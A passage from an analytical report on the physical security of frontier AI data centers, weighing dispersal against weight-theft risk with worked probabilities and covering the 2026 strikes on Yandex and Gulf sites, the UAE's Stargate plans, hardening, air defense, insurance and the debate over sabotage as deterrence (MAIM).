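The average loss stays the same, because each site has a fifth of the capacity and a 10 percent chance of destruction:

5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1, or 10 percent

Dispersal makes the company more likely to lose at least one site, with a 41 percent chance, but the chance of losing more than half the capacity is under 1 percent. For a training run, this is worthwhile. If a company loses one of five equal sites halfway through a 90-day run, and the others have complete copies of the model, the remaining 45 days of work take about 56 days, so the model is finished 11 days late.

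Theft works the other way, because a thief needs only one copy. If each site with the weights has an independent 2 percent chance of a breach, the chance of losing the weights from at least one of the five is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096, or 9.6 percent

To get back to 2 percent overall, the company would have to reduce the risk at each of the five sites to 0.4 percent, a fifth of the risk at the original campus. Each site would also need its own guards and vetted technicians.

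A company can avoid some of this by keeping the weights at only some of its sites. The others could prepare training data, run older models or store encrypted backups without the keys. The table compares four arrangements, assuming that sites fail independently.

| Arrangement | Chance that no site can run the model | Chance that a thief gets all the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One campus | 10% | 2% |
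| Five sites, all with the weights | 0.001% | 9.6% |
| Five sites, two with the weights | 1% | 4.0% |
| Five sites, each with a different fifth of the weights | 41% | 0.0000003% |

Keeping the weights at two of the five sites looks like the best compromise, as long as the other three have enough useful work to do. If both sites were destroyed, another could load a backup once somebody delivered the key. Dividing the weights among all five seems to give almost perfect protection against theft, but losing any one site or its connection would stop the model. The tiny theft figure also assumes that a thief would have to find a separate way into each site.

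### Sites that fail together

The weakest assumption in these calculations is that the sites are destroyed independently of one another. Suppose each site still has a 10 percent chance of destruction, but this now includes a 3 percent chance of a missile campaign that destroys all five. The chance of losing all five then rises from 0.001 percent to about 3 percent, and nearly all of that risk comes from the shared event, as with the seven cables in one corridor.

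In October 2026, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The attacks were retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around cities. The three sites also housed Yandex's supercomputers, whose American-designed chips Russia will struggle to replace. Having three sites gave Yandex little protection because Ukraine could reach all of them.

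If each of five sites has a 2 percent risk of theft and the risks are independent, the chance of a theft from at least one site is about 9.6 percent. The chance falls to about 5.9 percent if half of each site's risk comes from a flaw they all share, such as one administrator's account that opens every site. Extra copies add less risk when a single break-in would expose all of them anyway. This is no reason to make the sites identical, because a saboteur could use the same flaw to stop all five.

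A developer can also get some of the benefit of dispersal on a single campus. If each building has its own substation and cooling, a fire or small attack is less likely to stop the whole campus, and the company doesn't need to guard weights in another city. This layout also avoids long-distance links and fits the draft SL5 rule that a weight enclave must stay within one facility. But substations a mile apart offer little protection against a sustained missile campaign.

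### The UAE's 5-gigawatt campus

The United Arab Emirates faces this choice with one of the largest AI projects outside the United States. During President Trump's visit in 2025, the two countries announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, leads the project with American partners. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion. In return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centers in the United States.

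The original plan put the whole project on about 10 square miles. In April 2026, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of the site, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and came under attack during the war. Reuters reported that the location had not been public, but nobody could have hidden a campus that size from satellites for long.

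Six unnamed people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the plan (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The first phase will probably go ahead at the original site with added protection against air attack, and the other 4 gigawatts will probably be spread over several locations around the country. Officials are considering underground buildings, and possibly sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The new design includes air defenses and will probably also include blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

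It is unclear how much of this will happen. Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect cost and schedule. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) had no independent confirmation, and G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned. In late October, G42 was still describing a single 5-gigawatt campus, with the first 200 MW due in 2026, according to *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes). These accounts could all be true if the government has changed its mind about the later phases but has not finished the new plan.

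OpenAI's role is also unsettled. It had not signed a lease by September, according to the Wall Street Journal report mentioned earlier, but told Reuters it was making "good progress" on infrastructure in the UAE. In early November its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, on subjects ranging from government permits to investment (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that investment funds in the region were also discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The relationship is continuing, but agreements to use AI in government and business do not commit OpenAI to renting the campus.

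The benefit of dispersal here depends on the number of sites, which nobody has announced. Five sites of 1 gigawatt would each be about as large as the biggest campuses operating today, so Iran could easily find them. Twenty-five sites of 200 MW would be less attractive targets, but if all of them held the same weights and each had a 2 percent chance of a breach, the chance of theft would be about 40 percent. The UAE could reduce that risk by running the most capable models at only a few sites.

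Every site in the UAE would still be within Iran's reach. The UAE's mountains are in the north and northeast, closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is. Some are in Fujairah, where most of the country's submarine cables land. A site there would have short connections to the cables, but it would also put more of the country's digital infrastructure in one area.

### Rock, concrete and heat

Rock can protect chips from most drones and many missiles, but the chips' heat still has to get out. Take a 200 MW site cooled by outside air that warms by 20°C as it passes through. Each kilogram of air can then carry away about 20 kilojoules, so the site needs:

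200,000 kilojoules per second ÷ 20 = 10,000 kg of air per second

That airflow is more than 8,000 cubic meters per second. If the air moves at 10 meters per second, the vents need a total opening of over 800 square meters, about the area of three tennis courts. Water can carry the heat to the surface through pipes much smaller than these vents, but then the cooling equipment outside is exposed. The power lines and usually the transformers are outside too, so an attacker may be able to stop the chips without reaching them.

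Building underground protects the most expensive equipment better than it protects the service. This is still useful, because a damaged cooling unit is easier to replace than a hall full of chips. It also helps against theft, since a tunnel has few entrances to guard.

No public figure exists for what hardening the Emirati sites would cost, but it is possible to estimate how much would be worth paying. If protection reduces the chance of losing a $30 billion cluster from 10 to 5 percent, the expected saving is:

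0.05 × $30 billion = $1.5 billion

Hardening that costs less than $1.5 billion, or 5 percent of the cluster's price, would pay for itself even without counting lost work. Strong walls might fit within that budget, since most of the cluster's price is computing equipment, but a cavern large enough for a whole gigawatt of equipment might not.

### Interceptors and insurance

Air defense can protect a compute site without adding copies of the weights, but dispersal makes air defense more expensive. Suppose a country has 50 interceptors, each of which stops one drone, and an enemy has 40 drones. If all the compute is on one campus, the interceptors can stop the whole attack. If the country divides the compute and interceptors evenly among five distant sites, each site gets ten interceptors. The enemy can then send all 40 drones to one site, and 30 will get through. Protecting every site against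 the full attack would take 200 interceptors.

Russia's campaign in Ukraine has had a similar effect. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* explains that cheap drones use up expensive interceptors and force defenders to protect a wider area, even if many of the drones miss. A Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million, roughly 100 times as much as one of the Iranian drones described earlier. Interceptors are also scarce worldwide. ComplexDiscovery reported in August 2026 that the shortage had led Ukraine to develop its own jet-powered interceptor drone. Cheaper interceptors and jamming could make it practical to defend many sites against drones, but not against ballistic missiles.

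Developers cannot solve this problem on their own, because governments decide where missile defenses go. A data center has to compete for those defenses with cities, air bases and power plants.

Insurance is a poor substitute for physical protection. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so an owner has to buy separate cover. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that insuring data centers in the Gulf has become more expensive. If a $30 billion cluster has a 10 percent chance of destruction in a given year, an insurer would have to charge $3 billion a year to break even. Dividing the cluster equally among five sites leaves that average cost unchanged but reduces the largest loss from a single strike to $6 billion. This makes cover easier to find, unless the insurer expects one war to destroy all five sites.

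War exclusions also cause disputes when the attacker's identity is unclear. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which the US government attributed to Russia, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, who argued that a war exclusion applied. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023, and insurers have since tightened their wording on state-backed cyberattacks. A developer whose training run fails because of suspected sabotage might spend years arguing with its insurers over who was responsible. Even if they pay, the money cannot undo the theft of weights or restore the developer's position relative to its competitors.

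### The case for staying vulnerable

Some strategists think making AI sites too hard to destroy could be dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that powerful states would sabotage any rival that came close to dominating the world through AI. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

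The argument begins with superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental work. A country that had it alone might develop weapons its rivals could not resist, and might even be able to disable their nuclear forces. Rivals could not rely on a promise that it would never do so, and they would also be in danger if the country lost control of the system. They would therefore have strong reasons to stop the project before it succeeded, by corrupting training runs, attacking power supplies or, as a last resort, bombing data centers.

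Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that deterrence through the threat of sabotage is feasible because frontier AI needs enormous, hot buildings that are hard to put underground, as well as chips from fragile supply chains. A country that knows a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage has less reason to attempt one. The clearest red line they propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. They want governments to explain in advance what they would do at each stage of a confrontation, so that a small act of sabotage can serve as a warning instead of starting a war.

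This implies that data centers should be far from cities, so that an attack kills fewer people, and open enough for rivals to see what is happening there. Governments should avoid hardening them in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. A site built inside a mountain might seem prudent to its owner but convince a rival that it has to act before the site becomes too hard to attack.

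Preventing theft could have a similar effect, because stolen weights would help a rival catch up and reduce its need for sabotage. A defender of the proposal makes this point in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and calls theft arguably the same kind of attack. A developer that reached SL5 might therefore leave a determined rival with disruption as its best option. That is a reason to improve physical protection along with security against theft, but not a good reason to let a rival have the weights.

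### Objections to sabotage as deterrence

A rival can only stop a dangerous project that it can recognize. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centers are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that cost relatively little to train. The spying needed to judge a rival's progress can also look like an attempt to steal the model.

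Invented numbers show how easily this could go wrong. Suppose one of 100 large AI sites is running a dangerous project. Spies recognize it 90 percent of the time, but also misjudge each harmless site 5 percent of the time. The share of alarms that are correct is about:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15, or 15 percent

A government that bombed a site after every alarm would usually hit the wrong site. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to check, and that inspections could eventually make the checks more reliable. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact red lines. But their main red line would be hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, most frontier companies plan to automate AI research. Rivals would have to decide how much automation is too much while these companies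 gradually added more.

Sabotage could also start the war it is supposed to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging attack, possibly including a cyberattack. China might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war, and the United States might then ignore China's threats of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates this danger, and that agreed warnings and limits would make it easier to control. They have a point, since states would consider sabotage even if nobody had named it. But announcing a policy of sabotage could make each side quicker to suspect and attack the other.

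*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* expresses the difference from nuclear deterrence as an equation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a country deciding whether to launch a nuclear first strike. Let π be the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, V the value of success, D the damage from retaliation if it fails and I the cost of acting. The strike breaks even when:

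πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

With D = 100 and I = 1, success has to be worth 102 if π is 0.5, but 1,920 if π is 0.05. An arsenal that is likely to survive makes striking first a terrible choice, so both sides can safely wait. Waiting is not safe in the model's version of an AI race, because the winner dominates so completely that the loser can never retaliate, and both sides suffer if the winner loses control of its AI.

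Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two cases differ and say their proposal relies on stopping a project early instead of retaliating later. The model supports their fear that a race would be unstable, but it does not show that threats of sabotage would stabilize it, since a country that expects to be safe after winning has a reason to hurry.

A more practical difficulty is that a country could disperse training across many sites, move the work after an attack or build in secret. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. This is a stronger objection to stopping a whole country's AI industry than to delaying one training run, which may depend on a few campuses. But training methods that need little communication between sites will make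 even a single run harder to stop. The commenter who defended the proposal suggests that governments could agree to keep their computing power centralized. That would mean choosing to stay vulnerable, which requires more trust than the United States and China have now.

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite. Both countries would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would disperse, hide, harden and defend its own in case the promise failed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise aims to discourage conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. *AI Security Priorities* adds the threat of punishment. It calls for a detailed, mostly classified US plan for responding to weight theft or attacks on AI infrastructure, and a shorter public statement to warn adversaries. The responses could include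 sanctions and diplomatic measures.

The resilience approach seems more useful for most developers, because it also protects them against terrorists, fires and countries such as Iran that are not competing to build superintelligence. The case for staying vulnerable is strongest if one country could quickly gain a decisive lead. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven, and much of his disagreement with Hendrycks stems from that forecast.

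### What the strikes of 2026 show about deterrence

The attacks in the Gulf and Russia confirm that governments will bomb data centers during a war. Wildeford and Delaney had described missile strikes on data centers as beyond the pale, but that is no longer true once a war has started. The attacks also support the claim that large, fixed sites are hard to defend.

The Iranian and Ukrainian strikes are weak evidence for the rest of the theory, because neither country was trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes Iran's strategy as an attempt to counter military strength by inflicting economic pain. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) points to the Gulf states' choice of American technology and the US military's use of commercial cloud services.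 The strikes also came after both wars had begun, so they cannot show whether China or the United States would risk starting a war to stop a training run.

Iran's threat against Stargate UAE is a closer test of responses to sabotage threats. The UAE kept the project and reportedly decided to spread out and harden its later phases, as critics of the theory would expect. The comparison is imperfect because the UAE was building a commercial campus, not seeking world dominance, and because the threat may still have made tenants and investors more cautious.

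Iran has continued to make such threats. In an interview broadcast on November 30, its security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, promised that if the United States restarted the war, "This time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers" (Landymore (2026), in *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers*). This is also deterrence, but its purpose is to discourage an American attack on Iran rather than to limit AI.

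### Where to build

An inland site is safe from ships and coastal storms, which makes it a good choice for training. A site that serves overseas users benefits more from being near a cable landing station, though the two should not be so close that one attack disables both. Being inland gives little protection against long-range weapons, as the strikes on Yandex showed.

For an American developer, a domestic site is usually better protected against theft and bombardment. It is far from most hostile missile forces, and American authorities can help vet the staff. A site in an allied country may get power sooner and serve local users better, but the host government controls the police, the courts and the air defenses. The host's alliances can also make the site a target. Iran's Revolutionary Guards put G42 on their list of technology targets, one of only two non-American companies on it.

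A country under attack may have to move its data abroad. Ukraine moved government data to foreign clouds in 2022 to protect it from Russian missiles, but the Atlantic Council (2026) warns that the move made Ukraine dependent on network connections that Russia can attack. For AI, a sensible compromise would be to train and store the most capable models at home and run less sensitive ones abroad, with enough domestic computing power for emergency services if the connections fail.

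The choice between a city and a remote area is harder. Cities have technicians, fire crews and several fiber routes, and governments are more likely to defend them against air attack. But an attack there could kill many civilians, and the laws of war require governments to keep military targets away from populated areas where feasible. A remote site has room for a wide perimeter where guards can spot intruders, and an attack on it would endanger fewer people, though that might also make an enemy more willing to attack. Building next to a military base, as at Al Dhafra, brings the data center closer to air defenses but also to something an enemy already wants to hit.

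In the United States, voters may decide before military planners do whether AI data centers are concentrated at one site or spread across many. Landymore reports that in the November 2026 elections, voters supported all but one of 41 local ballot measures on restricting AI data centers. If such restrictions push new campuses into more remote areas, developers will have to provide more of their own guards, firefighters and repair crews.
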